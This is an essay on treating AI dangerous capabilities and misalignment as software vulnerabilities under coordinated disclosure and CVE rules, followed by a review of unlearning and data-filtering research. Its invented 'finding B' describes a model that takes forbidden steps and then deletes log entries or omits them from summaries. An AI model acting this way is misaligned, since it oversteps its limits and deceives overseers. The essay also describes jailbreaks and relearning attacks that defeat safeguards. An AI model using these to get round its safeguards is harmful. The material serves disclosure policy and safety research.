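# Can misalignment and dangerous capabilities in AI be treated as vulnerabilities?

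## What a software vulnerability is and how it gets disclosed

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is the usual way of handling security problems in software. The person who finds a problem privately tells the vendor (the company or project that makes the software), and the public learns of it once the vendor has fixed the code or a deadline has passed. The US Food and Drug Administration includes the practice in its guidance for medical devices, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires software manufacturers to adopt it (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024, *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*).

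Developers and outside testers of AI models now also make findings that don't look much like coding errors. A test may show that a model can do something that could cause severe harm, or that it tends to act against the wishes of the people who built it or use it. It is an open question whether the practice used for software vulnerabilities can handle such findings. Security researchers were asking a version of this question by 2020. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) works through a thought experiment about what would change if flaws in machine-learning systems received the same catalogue numbers as software bugs.

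### Two definitions

The broader of the two common definitions comes from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated disclosures since 1988. *Vulnerability*, a page of CERT/CC's public guide, defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy. A security policy is a rule about who may do what with a system. An explicit policy might be a written rule that only administrators can read the payroll file. Users also assume that a photo viewer won't give the sender of a photo control of the computer, and this unwritten rule is an implicit policy.

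CERT/CC says vulnerabilities can come from programmers' mistakes, but also from configuration and design decisions, unexpected interactions between systems, and changes in the environment. Faster computers, for instance, have made some old encryption methods insecure even though their code hasn't changed.

The narrower definition comes from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program, which runs the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Its *Terminology* page, last revised in March 2021, defines a vulnerability as a flaw in a software, firmware, hardware or service component that someone can exploit, harming the component's confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means that outsiders cannot read data they shouldn't, integrity means that they cannot alter it, and availability means that the system keeps working for the people who need it.

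The catalogue's current wording is broader. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August 2026, keep the clause about confidentiality, integrity and availability and add CERT/CC's wording after a semicolon, so it is unclear whether a problem has to satisfy both. A later rule supports the looser reading, since it counts any "violation of security policy" as a security impact. Practice also varies. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation, one of the bodies that assign catalogue numbers, quotes a version with only the first clause, and Cattell and colleagues mention a weakness in Cylance's malware detector that was the subject of a public CERT/CC note but never got a CVE number. Under the 2026 rules, an assigning body that cannot decide should err towards giving a number, and it may not reject a problem merely because the product is an AI system.

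In what follows, "vulnerability" keeps CERT/CC's meaning.

### One bug, from discovery to patch

Suppose a researcher is testing a free software library that opens image files. She finds that a picture with a false width in its header makes the library write past the end of the memory set aside for the image. An attacker can put instructions in the excess data and take control of the computer of anyone who opens the picture. Programmers call this a buffer overflow, and it is a very common kind of security bug. This example is invented, but the steps that follow come from CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*.

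The researcher is the finder, and once she writes to the library's maintainers she is also the reporter. The maintainers, who count as the vendor even if they are volunteers, first validate the report by reproducing the crash and checking that nobody has reported it before. They rank it against their other pending work, then write and test a patch privately. OpenSSF's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* recommends that projects set up a private place for this work in advance, along with an embargo list of people who will be told about the problem before everyone else.

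Hundreds of other programs include the library, and their makers need the patch too. The researcher can ask a coordinator such as CERT/CC to contact them, pass information between them and settle a common publication date. Everyone keeps the bug secret until that date, a period called the embargo. CERT/CC allows 45 days by default, which it says is already tough for a large organisation. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for bugs in other companies' products, allows 90. The parties can move the date. Evidence that attackers are already using the bug is a strong reason to publish sooner. CERT/CC's reasons to wait include a vendor that is still making progress in good faith and a bug that affects safety-critical systems.

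On the agreed day, the maintainers release the patch with an advisory that describes the problem. Installing patches takes effort, and the people who run the affected systems tend to put it off unless the advisory gives them a reason to hurry. CERT/CC warns that far fewer of them install a "silent fix", which a vendor ships without mentioning what it repairs.

The bug also gets a CVE identifier. The organisation whose remit fits best, often the vendor, gets the first chance to assign it, and under the CVE Program's rules must publish the catalogue record within 72 hours of making the identifier public. One identifier covers all the products that share the faulty code. Scanning tools and patching rules rely on these identifiers, so a problem without one can easily be overlooked. Spring and colleagues describe how a scanning tool that recognises version 2.2.31 of the Apache web server can look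 up CVE-2017-9788 and report that the server needs an update. They add that when US government rules require civilian agencies to patch all "known" vulnerabilities, officials usually take "known" to mean listed in the National Vulnerability Database, which accepts only entries with a CVE identifier.

### Fix and mitigation

The patch in this story is a fix, meaning that it removes the vulnerability. Spring and colleagues also count retiring the vulnerable system as a fix, since a library that nobody runs cannot harm anyone. A mitigation reduces the harm but leaves the vulnerability in place. While the maintainers are still writing the patch, a company that knows of the bug could set its mail server to reject pictures with malformed headers, or keep the machines that open outside images on a separate part of its network. An attacker who found another way to deliver the picture could still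 exploit the faulty code. CERT/CC's *Analysis and Remediation* presents mitigation instructions as something a vendor can offer in the interim. For machine-learning systems, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, instead advises that disclosures put mitigations ahead of patches, because patches for such systems often remove the vulnerability only partly and are expensive or reduce performance.

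### The conditions behind the bargain

In coordinated disclosure, the finder agrees to delay publishing, the vendor agrees to fix the flaw, and users go without a warning for some weeks. The theory is that a warning without a fix helps attackers more than it helps users. This arrangement works for the image library because of several facts that nobody involved has to think about.

The problem is discrete, in that the researcher can point to the lines of code that cause it. The CVE catalogue depends on problems being discrete, because under its rules assigning bodies count problems as separate vulnerabilities if a vendor could fix each one independently.

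Somebody usually owns the code, too, but CERT/CC has dealt with a case where nobody did. It published a note warning that every classifier trained by gradient descent, the standard method of fitting a model to data, is open to inputs designed to make it misclassify. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes how hard it was to work out whom to tell. The researchers who defined the algorithm could write another paper, but that wouldn't fix systems already in use, and there was no easy way to learn which products contained such a model.

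An owner can help only if it can make the repair and get it to users. Hosted services and app stores deliver repairs quickly. CERT/CC observes that repairing an internet-connected household device may mean replacing the hardware, which might never happen. Somebody then has to check that the repair worked. The researcher can run her malformed picture against the new version and see whether the memory still overflows. Cattell and colleagues argue that machine-learning models lack such distinct exploited and unexploited states, and that users of a hosted model often cannot tell which version they are using.

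Finally, the secrecy is temporary. CERT/CC warns that leaks become more likely as an embargo lasts longer and includes more people, and that someone else can find the same vulnerability independently. The parties can accept these risks for 45 or 90 days because they are waiting for a patch. If they didn't expect one, they would be keeping a secret that was increasingly likely to get out.

These conditions do not have to hold perfectly, and the practice covers problems that the vendor will never patch. CERT/CC will not stay silent indefinitely about a vulnerability that has no fix, because, it says, other people routinely discover and disclose the same problems. The CVE Program assigns numbers to vulnerabilities whether or not a fix exists, and has a tag for products whose makers no longer repair them. When a vendor will never patch a problem, though, users can usually still stop using the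 product, which counts as a fix.

### Terms for AI systems

Talk about AI models needs some further vocabulary, which the table sets out with an invented example for each term.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability | Something a model can do that could cause severe harm | A model can guide a novice through growing a lethal pathogen |
| Disposition | What a model tends to do in given circumstances, as distinct from what it is able to do | A model nearly always asks before it deletes a file |
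| Misalignment | A disposition to act against what the developer or user intends | A coding model, asked to make a program pass its tests, often rewrites the tests instead |
| Safeguard | A measure on or around a model to stop harmful use | Training that makes the model refuse to write malware; a filter that blocks such answers |
| Jailbreak | An input that gets a model past its safeguards | A user asks for the malware as part of a scene in a novel, and the model supplies it |
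| Flaw | Conditions or behaviours of an AI system that allow the violation of a policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects | A recruitment model marks applicants down for foreign-sounding names |
| Hazard | A set of conditions that may lead to an incident | A company lets a model make payments with no human check |
| Incident | A real event that has caused harm, loss or a policy violation | The model pays a forged invoice |

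A model's capabilities (what it can do) are easily confused with its dispositions (what it tends to do). A model may be able to write working malware but refuse nearly everyone who asks, and a jailbreak gets it to comply anyway. A single success shows that a model can do something, but establishing a tendency requires measuring its rate over many trials.

The last three definitions follow Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, a proposal for a common system of reporting flaws in AI. They define a flaw by taking CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability and extending the policy in question beyond security to safety and other unwanted effects, so every vulnerability in an AI system is also a flaw. Neither "flaw" nor "vulnerability" has a settled meaning yet. Cattell and colleagues define a flaw as any unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope of the model's design, which would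 exclude a harmful behaviour that the developer had foreseen and accepted. Longpre and colleagues define "vulnerability" and "hazard" in the same words, as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, but say that safety engineers use "hazard" and security specialists use "vulnerability".

### Findings A and B

Two invented cases illustrate the findings at issue. Both are evaluation findings, meaning that testers learned them by testing a model before any incident.

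In finding A, an outside team tests a new model on a network without internet access. The testers give it the source code of several widely used programs and tell it to look for weaknesses, without hinting where they might be. Without help, the model finds flaws that nobody had reported and writes working code to exploit them. Each flaw is an ordinary vulnerability in one of the programs, and the testers can report it just as the researcher reported the image bug. Finding A itself is that the model can do this, and could do it again with programs the testers never gave it.

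In finding B, a team gives a model long office tasks and logs everything the model does so that the developer can read it. In a few percent of runs, the model takes a step its instructions forbid, then deletes the log entry or leaves the step out of its summary. No attacker or jailbreak is involved. When the team repeats a task in the same words, the model usually behaves as it should.

People disagree about whether either definition of a vulnerability covers A or B, but the testers' more pressing problem is how to disclose what they found. CERT/CC reduces coordinated disclosure to two questions: what to do with the knowledge, and who else needs to know what, and when. The people involved keep asking these questions until there is nothing left to do and nobody left to tell. The researcher with the malformed picture could write to the maintainers and wait for a patch. The teams behind A and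 B can also write to the model's developer, but they do not know whether a patch will follow.

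## Arguments over whether a capability or a disposition counts as a vulnerability

According to Longpre and Appel in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, developers that invite outside reports about their AI systems often accept only security-related flaws. A finding that doesn't count as a vulnerability may therefore have no reporting channel, so the definition matters in practice to the teams behind findings A and B.

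### The findings under each definition

The older clause of the CVE definition requires a weakness in a product, the possibility that someone exploits it, and harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability. In finding A, the harm falls on the programs whose flaws the model exploits, while the model's own confidentiality, integrity and availability are unaffected. The CVE Program also forbids the organizations that assign CVE IDs from treating general-purpose malicious code as a vulnerability. Malware exploits weaknesses in other products but is not itself a weakness in them, and much the same is true of a model that writes exploits.

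In finding B, a model takes a forbidden step in a few percent of runs and then hides it. Deleting a log entry damages the integrity of a record, but nobody has exploited anything, and when the model only omits the step from its summary, every file is intact. The clause therefore covers the deleted entries at most. An older CVE definition, on NVD's *Vulnerabilities* page, fits the finding even less well because it places the weakness in "computational logic (e.g., code)".

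CERT/CC's definition requires only conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of a security policy. The developer's instructions state what the model may do, and the model did something else, so Finding B meets this definition if those instructions count as a security policy.

Finding A is harder to classify, because it is unclear whose policy is relevant. The developer's terms of use probably forbid customers to attack other people's computers. If the model helps any customer who asks, a missing safeguard allows violations of that policy, and the vulnerability is the missing safeguard rather than the capability. The relevant policies could instead be those of everyone who runs the affected programs. The capability helps people violate those policies, but so does a good textbook on software exploitation.

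Spring and colleagues repeat an analogy that one of them, Allen Householder, had used earlier. Buildings had no aeroplane-related vulnerabilities before aeroplanes existed, and the invention of aeroplanes made them vulnerable without any change in their construction. On this account, the model in finding A corresponds to the aeroplane, and the vulnerability is in the other software.

### The thought experiment of 2020

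Spring and colleagues conducted a thought experiment about giving CVE identifiers to flaws in machine learning. They considered each of the six services that make up vulnerability management, separately for algorithms (the mathematical procedures that produce models) and trained models (the resulting files). Their example of an algorithm flaw came from CERT/CC's note on gradient descent. For trained models, they used a T-shirt whose printed pattern hid its wearer from two popular person-detection models.

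| Service | If the algorithm gets the identifier | If the trained model gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Little changes, except that academics who publish attacks now count as vulnerability finders | Much the same, though some models exist too briefly to merit an identifier |
| Report intake | The usual severity score comes out at its maximum, 10.0 | Most models probably score above 9.0 |
| Analysis | Nobody knows a secure way to train with the algorithm | The cause is still unknown, but a concrete case suggests mitigations, such as infrared cameras |
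| Coordination | The algorithm has no clear owner, and no list shows which products use it | No list shows which products use the model or its derivatives |
| Disclosure | Academics usually publish without warning anyone, against security norms | The same conflict arises |
| Response | Scanners cannot detect the algorithm inside a product, and there is no fix to install | Detection is still hard, but the advice to users can be more specific |

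The tools fitted badly, as the severity score shows. The score is based on the "reasonable worst case", and an algorithm can be used in almost any system. The same identifier would cover an attack that makes a car's autopilot change lanes, so the score has to account for a possible crash. Spring and colleagues suspected that the scoring system was at fault.

Spring and colleagues also applied the CVE rules of the time to the gradient descent note and concluded that it seemed to deserve an identifier. Several CERT/CC staff disagreed. They thought it belonged in a separate catalogue of weakness types, which lists "buffer overflow" but not the bug in any particular program. They were also troubled that the algorithm had no owner and that attackers could reach only some of the products that used it. Spring and colleagues made no recommendation.

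Their examples were all attacks with deceptive inputs, and they set aside qualities such as fairness as outside security. Findings A and B are harder cases than the T-shirt, which at least involves an attacker and a model answer that anyone can see is wrong. Even with the T-shirt, the process had difficulty with severity, ownership and repair.

However, the CVE catalogue evidently includes a problem that was fixed by improving a model. CVE-2019-8760 is a vulnerability in Apple's Face ID, and the recorded fix was "improving Face ID machine learning models", though Apple released no details.

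### Proposals for a wider category

Other researchers have proposed new categories instead of broadening the definition of a vulnerability. Cattell and colleagues define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside a model's intent and scope, and propose that developers document both in an extended model card for each model. The card would also list known problems that the developer does not expect to resolve within a year. Someone reporting a flaw would submit inputs and outputs that contradict the card. If the developer rejected the report, an independent panel could hear an appeal and examine confidential data that the reporter may not see.

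The panel would also have to judge statistical evidence, because people expect models to make some mistakes. A single message that gets past a spam filter is not a flaw, but an easy method for evading the filter probably is. Cattell and colleagues accept, however, that some behaviours are unacceptable even if they happen only once.

Finding B would probably count as a vulnerability under this scheme, since no developer would list concealment among a model's purposes. Whether finding A counts depends on what the developer wrote. A developer that advertises its model as a bug-finder has made the capability part of the model's intent, and one that releases a model "with no protections" has ruled out complaints about misuse. Cattell and colleagues would treat a use as in scope once it became common, regardless of what the model card says.

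Longpre and colleagues use a definition that refers instead to policies and covers safety as well as security. They credit it partly to *In House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), which Longpre and Appel summarise. A capability can violate such a policy even if the developer foresaw it, so both findings count as flaws. The 2025 paper also proposes a coordination centre that would pass reports to developers, hosting services, app makers and government agencies, and to the public after a delay. This matters for finding A because many of the people who could reduce the harm work outside the developer. However, the definition is so broad that almost any complaint qualifies, and somebody still has to decide how to handle each one.

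Longpre and colleagues (2026) define "hazard" and "vulnerability" in the same words, so by their standard A and B each count as both. In *Building Trust* (2024), Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues at the software company Red Hat argue for keeping the categories separate. They define a security vulnerability much as the older CVE clause does, and a safety hazard much as Cattell and colleagues define a flaw. They argue that a vulnerability is present from the moment someone codes it and that specialists can judge it, whereas a hazard may emerge years later as social expectations change, and judging it also takes ethicists, policymakers and the public. Under their proposal, a neutral committee would assign hazards their own numbers.

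Under this scheme, finding B is a hazard, while finding A is partly a security issue. Sidhpurwala and colleagues count it as a loss of confidentiality when a model reveals something its documentation says it should not, including non-public information that could cause widespread damage. Working exploit code for an unreported flaw seems to qualify. This stretches the usual meaning of confidentiality, because nobody was keeping the exploit secret before the model worked it out. Separate teams would also handle the two findings under the scheme, though Sidhpurwala and colleagues warn that organisations will miss risks if they manage security and safety in isolation.

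### The capability is the product's function

NVIDIA argues that a model under attack is usually performing as designed, and that the application around it has failed to control access or detect malicious queries. In its view, any CVE identifier should therefore go to the application. According to minutes of a CVE Board meeting, the program's AI working group similarly said that most issues arise in applications of models, not in the models themselves.

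The argument is strong for finding A. Software maintainers want a model that can find flaws in code so they can repair them. An attacker wants the same ability from the same model.

A product can work as designed and still be vulnerable. CERT/CC counts design decisions among the causes of vulnerabilities, and the CVE Program tells the organizations that assign CVE IDs to treat default settings that allow direct exploitation as vulnerabilities. Its rules also cite CVE-2020-29380, which concerns a protocol that sends data unencrypted, as a case where attitudes to an accepted practice had changed. Microsoft's *Definition of a Security Vulnerability*, which follows the older CVE wording, lists removing functionality from a product entirely as a possible mitigation.

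These precedents work best where the owner can restrict the dangerous function or do without it. If a model needs the same skill to defend software as to attack it, calling that skill a vulnerability amounts to asking the developer to make the model worse at defense. How far developers can separate the two uses is an empirical question.

### Misalignment needs no attacker

Sidhpurwala and colleagues describe AI security as protecting a system from threats, and AI safety as making sure the system doesn't become a threat itself. In finding B, the threat comes from the product. Nobody crafted the input, and the testers cannot name anyone who would exploit what they found.

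CERT/CC's definition, however, mentions a policy violation but no attacker. Security teams also have long experience with insiders who misuse access they legitimately hold. A model that deletes entries from a log it has permission to edit does something similar.

That is a reasonable answer on the definition, but it doesn't justify the embargo. Even if finding B is a vulnerability, publishing it would help attackers little unless they could trigger the behaviour on purpose. During an embargo, users would keep trusting summaries that sometimes omit a forbidden step.

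### There is no faulty line to locate

A language model's weights are billions of numbers, and nobody can identify which ones cause the deleted log entries. Cattell and colleagues note that repairing a model may involve retraining it, changing its architecture or redefining its purpose. Spring and colleagues feared that if no one could say what to change, researchers might see an identifier as a black mark against their work and stop sharing their models.

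A finder can instead identify the problem by what the model does. CVE records may state that the cause is unknown, but only if the assigning body cannot determine it. A report on finding B could give the model version, the wording of the tasks and the share of runs in which the model hid something. Longpre and Appel recommend including such frequencies. Cattell and colleagues would keep the reported examples and rerun them on later versions, because a problem that disappears in one version can return in another.

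Counting the problems is harder, because the CVE rules count problems separately if they can be fixed independently. The developer can find that out only by trying a fix, such as training the model to stop deleting log entries. If the model also stops leaving steps out of its summaries, there was probably one problem; otherwise there were two.

### Severity depends on the world outside the model

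The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this case in *AI safety is not a model property*, published by AI as Normal Technology in 2024. They point out that the malicious part of a phishing email is the web page or attachment behind it, which the model has no access to, so a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. They argue the same about biological weapons. In their view, the information is already online, the hard steps are obtaining materials, growing cells and spreading the result, and most questions about those steps look like ordinary biology. They conclude that defences against misuse, such as email scanners, belong mainly where attackers use a model's output.

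*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) draws a related distinction between work on a model's general properties and the traditional safety engineering practice of assessing a system in its setting. For a self-driving car, the setting includes the road layout, speed limits and weather. Setting also matters for Finding B, since the tendency might do little harm in a model that drafts meeting minutes but a great deal in one that approves payments.

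Ordinary vulnerabilities have this property too, and people still report them. Spring and colleagues favour a method that lets each affected party set its own priorities instead of using one score for everybody. Narayanan and Kapoor also limit their claim. They wrote mainly about misuse, said that the argument applies less strongly to accidents and some other failures, and made an exception for AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which is harmful however it is used. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to their essay, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or setting around it, and that where each belongs has to be judged case by case.

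Their essay even supports reporting findings like A. They want testers to focus on what new models let attackers do, so that others can prepare. But they reject the idea that the developer can deal with such a finding alone, by changing the model. They also judged that openly released models added little risk in automated vulnerability detection, but they were comparing the models with the tools and defences of 2024, and someone has to repeat that comparison as models improve.

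### The word promises a fix

Many organisations require their staff to fix any vulnerability with a CVE identifier within a set time. Partly for this reason, some CERT/CC analysts were reluctant to give the gradient descent problem an identifier, since the only known remedy was to surround the model with other defences. Spring and colleagues describe a possible outcome in which everyone knows which systems are exposed and nobody can do anything about it. They call this overly dramatic, but the same worry applies to findings A and B. A customer or minister who hears of a "vulnerability" in a model may assume that a patch is coming.

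The CVE Program also assigns identifiers to vulnerabilities that have no fix, so an identifier does not imply that a fix exists. If a fix is incomplete, an assigning body may issue a new identifier for what remains. Spring and colleagues also describe a milder outcome, in which owners discover that they are running more risk than they thought and reconsider whether they need the system or should protect it better. That would be useful even without a patch, but patching rules would have to allow for vulnerabilities that nobody can patch, and the rules Spring and colleagues describe do not.

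### What the frame offers

The main argument for calling A and B vulnerabilities is that software vulnerabilities already have disclosure processes that help protect the people who report them. Longpre and Appel report that many researchers who find flaws in AI systems tell nobody, or tell only one developer when several have the same problem. Terms of service that forbid reverse engineering or automated data collection can deter researchers from looking for flaws. Cattell and colleagues note that in software security, following the disclosure process helps finders show good faith and avoid legal trouble. US civilian agencies must have disclosure policies, and the EU's NIS 2 Directive requires operators of critical infrastructure to set up disclosure processes.

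Researchers have already used the disclosure procedure for a model's behaviour. In 2023 a team at Google found a way to make ChatGPT abandon its normal answers and reproduce text from its training data. They told OpenAI privately and published after the standard 90 days. Their finding was easier to classify than A or B because it involved an attack and a data leak, but it came from a trained model rather than a coding error.

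The CVE system also lets finders escalate the matter when a vendor refuses to act. If the responsible body declines to assign a number to a publicly disclosed vulnerability, or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising body must decide whether the vulnerability exists. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that developers need outside scrutiny for findings like A because they have an incentive not to test thoroughly. A developer that does may learn that its model is useful for hacking and that it cannot prevent this, and it would then have to admit that it was knowingly releasing such a model.

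Calling a finding a vulnerability does not secure all of these benefits. The CVE Program imposes no disclosure deadline, and legal duties depend on what each law covers. "Flaw" and "hazard" describe findings A and B more accurately, but people who prefer those terms have to create new protections. The 2025 paper therefore includes legal wording that developers could adopt to protect researchers who act in good faith.

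Under US product-liability law, a product can be defective even when its maker built it exactly as designed. Courts commonly ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. By the same reasoning, a model could be defective because of a capability its developer intended, if the developer could have built a comparably useful model without it.

The analogy is limited because liability claims usually follow an injury, whereas findings A and B come before one. Narayanan and Kapoor add that nobody yet understands well how to allocate liability for the misuse of a model. Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, objects more broadly that many proposed rules do not address the technical and strategic realities of building powerful AI safely.

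### What experiments can settle

Experiments bear most directly on the claim that a dangerous capability cannot be separated from the product's function. A developer can try to remove the capability and measure what else the model loses. If the useful skills survive, a reasonable alternative design exists, and "it works as designed" becomes a weak excuse. The result also bears on the worry about promising a fix, provided that the capability stays gone when someone tries to restore it.

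For finding B, the developer can retrain the model and test it on tasks outside the training. The test would show whether the tendency to conceal is gone or the model has only learned not to conceal things on familiar tasks. It would also show whether deleting log entries and writing incomplete summaries are one problem or two.

Experiments can only partly establish severity. Testers can compare what people achieve with and without a model, but the result changes as defences and rival models change.

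Experiments can't settle whether a rule that only the model breaks is a security policy, because that depends on how people choose to use the term. The CVE rules provide for such choices by requiring the program to consider whether to change its rules if a consensus develops around a "vulnerability-like" issue.

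## Experiments on removing a dangerous capability

Suppose the testers have reported finding A, and the developer wants to deal with its model's ability to find and exploit software flaws. It can block requests that would use the ability, retrain the finished model to lose it (called unlearning), or train a new model on data that leaves out the relevant material. Most experiments on unlearning and filtered training data concern hazardous biology, so their results apply only partly to finding A.

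### Blocking harmful requests

Safeguards leave the dangerous capability in the model. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and those who host their own models can also run classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 with safeguards that detect and block requests for high-risk cybersecurity work.

Such blocking also hinders defenders, so Anthropic runs a Cyber Verification Program through which security professionals can apply for access to the restricted uses. According to Anthropic's help page, software maintainers and independent researchers who apply as individuals can get only the tier for defensive work.

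Refusal training is fairly easy to bypass. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) used an automated attack to get answers to two questions that the openly released model Yi-34B had refused, in fewer than 50 steps. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, say that even the classifiers around hosted models fail against jailbreaks that are easy to find. The developer can block each jailbreak as it turns up, which is a kind of repair if the vulnerability in finding A is the missing safeguard, but the next jailbreak reaches the same capability.

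### Unlearning

Li and colleagues wrote 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, computer security and chemistry. The questions cover knowledge that is close to dangerous knowledge but not dangerous itself, and many later researchers have used them to test unlearning. Li and colleagues also devised an unlearning method called CUT, later versions of which are called RMU. CUT trains the model further on hazardous text, to push its internal activity towards that of a novice in the subject, and on ordinary Wikipedia text, to keep that activity close to what it was before.

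The table gives the percentage of questions that each of two models answered correctly. Random guessing would score about 25%. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters, or weights.

| Model | Hazardous biology | Hazardous computer security | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, before | 65.5 | 42.9 | 58.5 |
| Zephyr-7B, after | 29.3 | 24.9 | 57.0 |
| Yi-34B, before | 76.3 | 45.8 | 72.9 |
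| Yi-34B, after | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.0 |

Scores on the hazardous questions fell nearly to the level of guessing, while general knowledge declined only slightly. Neighbouring subjects suffered much more, with Zephyr losing most of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security. Li and colleagues did not try to remove chemistry knowledge because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage.

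They had some evidence that the knowledge was really gone. After 2,500 steps, the attack that had gotten past Yi-34B's refusals still produced only gibberish from the unlearned version, though they tried it on only two questions.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, set a stricter test. For example, unlearning has removed the fact that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 only if someone who examines the weights afterwards cannot tell whether the model originally learned 1948 or 1949. Formally, the mutual information between the new weights and the answer must be zero. Deeb and Roger approximated this test by giving unlearned models further training that did not contain the facts they would test. Any fact that came back must still have been in the weights. They worked mainly with the 8-billion-parameter version of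 Llama 3 and tried three unlearning methods, including RMU. The methods had mostly hidden the knowledge, since with each one the model recovered at least 88 percent of its earlier accuracy on facts from its original training.

Later work has largely confirmed this. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) covers several well-known methods applied to hazardous biology, none of which prevented relearning. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that unlearned models can also give worse answers to harmless questions that contain words from the forbidden topic.

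Newer methods hold up better. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports an experiment that retrained two unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B. After retraining, the version unlearned with a standard method again answered 63 percent of the hazardous biology questions correctly, close to the 65.5 percent Li and colleagues measured before any unlearning. The version unlearned with the new method answered 36 percent correctly. The test covered only a limited amount of retraining, and a more determined user could do more. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), which proposes another improved method, warns that practitioners may trust unlearning too much as a complete guarantee.

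### Filtering the training data

A model that was never trained on text about a subject should have no knowledge of it for an attacker to uncover. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text filtered to remove documents about hazardous biology. Their stricter filter dropped every document with two or more terms from a blocklist, about 8 percent of the main training set. For the last stage of training, a milder version used a classifier to restore documents that the blocklist had caught by mistake. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation used in training.

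When the filtered models judged answers without seeing the alternatives side by side, they did no better than chance on hazardous biology. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The filtered models also withstood further training on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models with existing safeguards added after training did.

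That is still less than a thousandth of the 550 billion tokens used to build each model. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that somebody who already had suitable data could undo the filtering for less than $100. Their experiments used models with up to 3 billion parameters that predict protein sequences instead of sentences. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse on viruses but hardly affected their performance on other proteins. Further training, which cost about $80 for the largest model, restored almost all of the lost performance. Protein models are much smaller than the leading chatbots, but their developers often rely on filtering and usually publish the weights.

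Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens out of the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve the rest of biology. Their largest token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they filtered whole documents, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. It was slightly worse at biology but no worse at other subjects. Restoring its medical ability took 13 times as much text as restoring that of a model made to unlearn medicine with RMU.

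Filtering depends on labelling enormous amounts of text correctly. When the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* caught 98 percent of the hazardous documents, only 44 percent of the documents it flagged were hazardous, according to *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025). Shilov and colleagues propose confining what a model learns from flagged text to a reserved set of weights, which the developer erases after training. Hazardous text that the labelling missed tends to affect the same weights, so these misses do less damage. They used this method to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. Reaching the same general knowledge took about 6 percent more computation. Relearning biology took seven times as much text as it did after RMU, and roughly as much as it did after filtering.

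*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) gives each sensitive subject its own removable module. A developer could then switch off a virology module for the public and leave it on for vetted laboratories, without training two models. In models of up to 5 billion parameters, removing a module had much the same effect as filtering the training data. Roland and colleagues expect that someone with enough data and computing power could partly restore the removed capability. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies a similar idea to mixture-of-experts models, which consist of many sub-networks and use only a few at a time.

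### Why hacking is harder to remove than biology

Much of the hazardous knowledge in biology consists of particular facts and laboratory methods, found in a fairly recognisable body of papers. A model doesn't need them to write essays and programs, or even to pass a general biology test. This knowledge can't be cleanly separated from harmless biology, as Zephyr's lost virology shows, but it is distinct enough to be a target for removal.

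Finding software flaws is much closer to ordinary programming. To find a buffer overflow, a model has to read code, work out what it does, and think of an input its author did not foresee. Programmers do the same when they debug their own work. Li and colleagues warn that unlearning security knowledge may harm defenders as much as attackers, because both use so much of the same knowledge. They suggest giving the public the unlearned model and approved users the original.

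Filtering dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data probably also helps less here. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could answer hazardous biology questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. In finding A, the testers gave the model the source code, which contained the evidence of each flaw. Even if a developer filtered out every manual on writing exploits, the model would still learn to reason about code from millions of ordinary programs.

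Roland and colleagues included a cybersecurity module, but trained it on research papers and left general code in the main part of the model. They measured how well their models predicted text in each field, but a model that predicts security papers badly may still be able to find bugs.

Anthropic made the most relevant attempt on a large commercial model. While training Opus 4.7, it experimented with ways to "differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, meaning to lower them more than other skills. The Decoder reported a big improvement in coding in the same release. The blogger thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, judged the model's cyber ability to be similar to that of its predecessor, Opus 4.6, and well short of Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model. If coding improved while cyber ability did not, Anthropic may have partly separated the two. Measuring how much its efforts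 contributed would require comparing Opus 4.7 with a version trained without them.

### Published weights cannot be recalled

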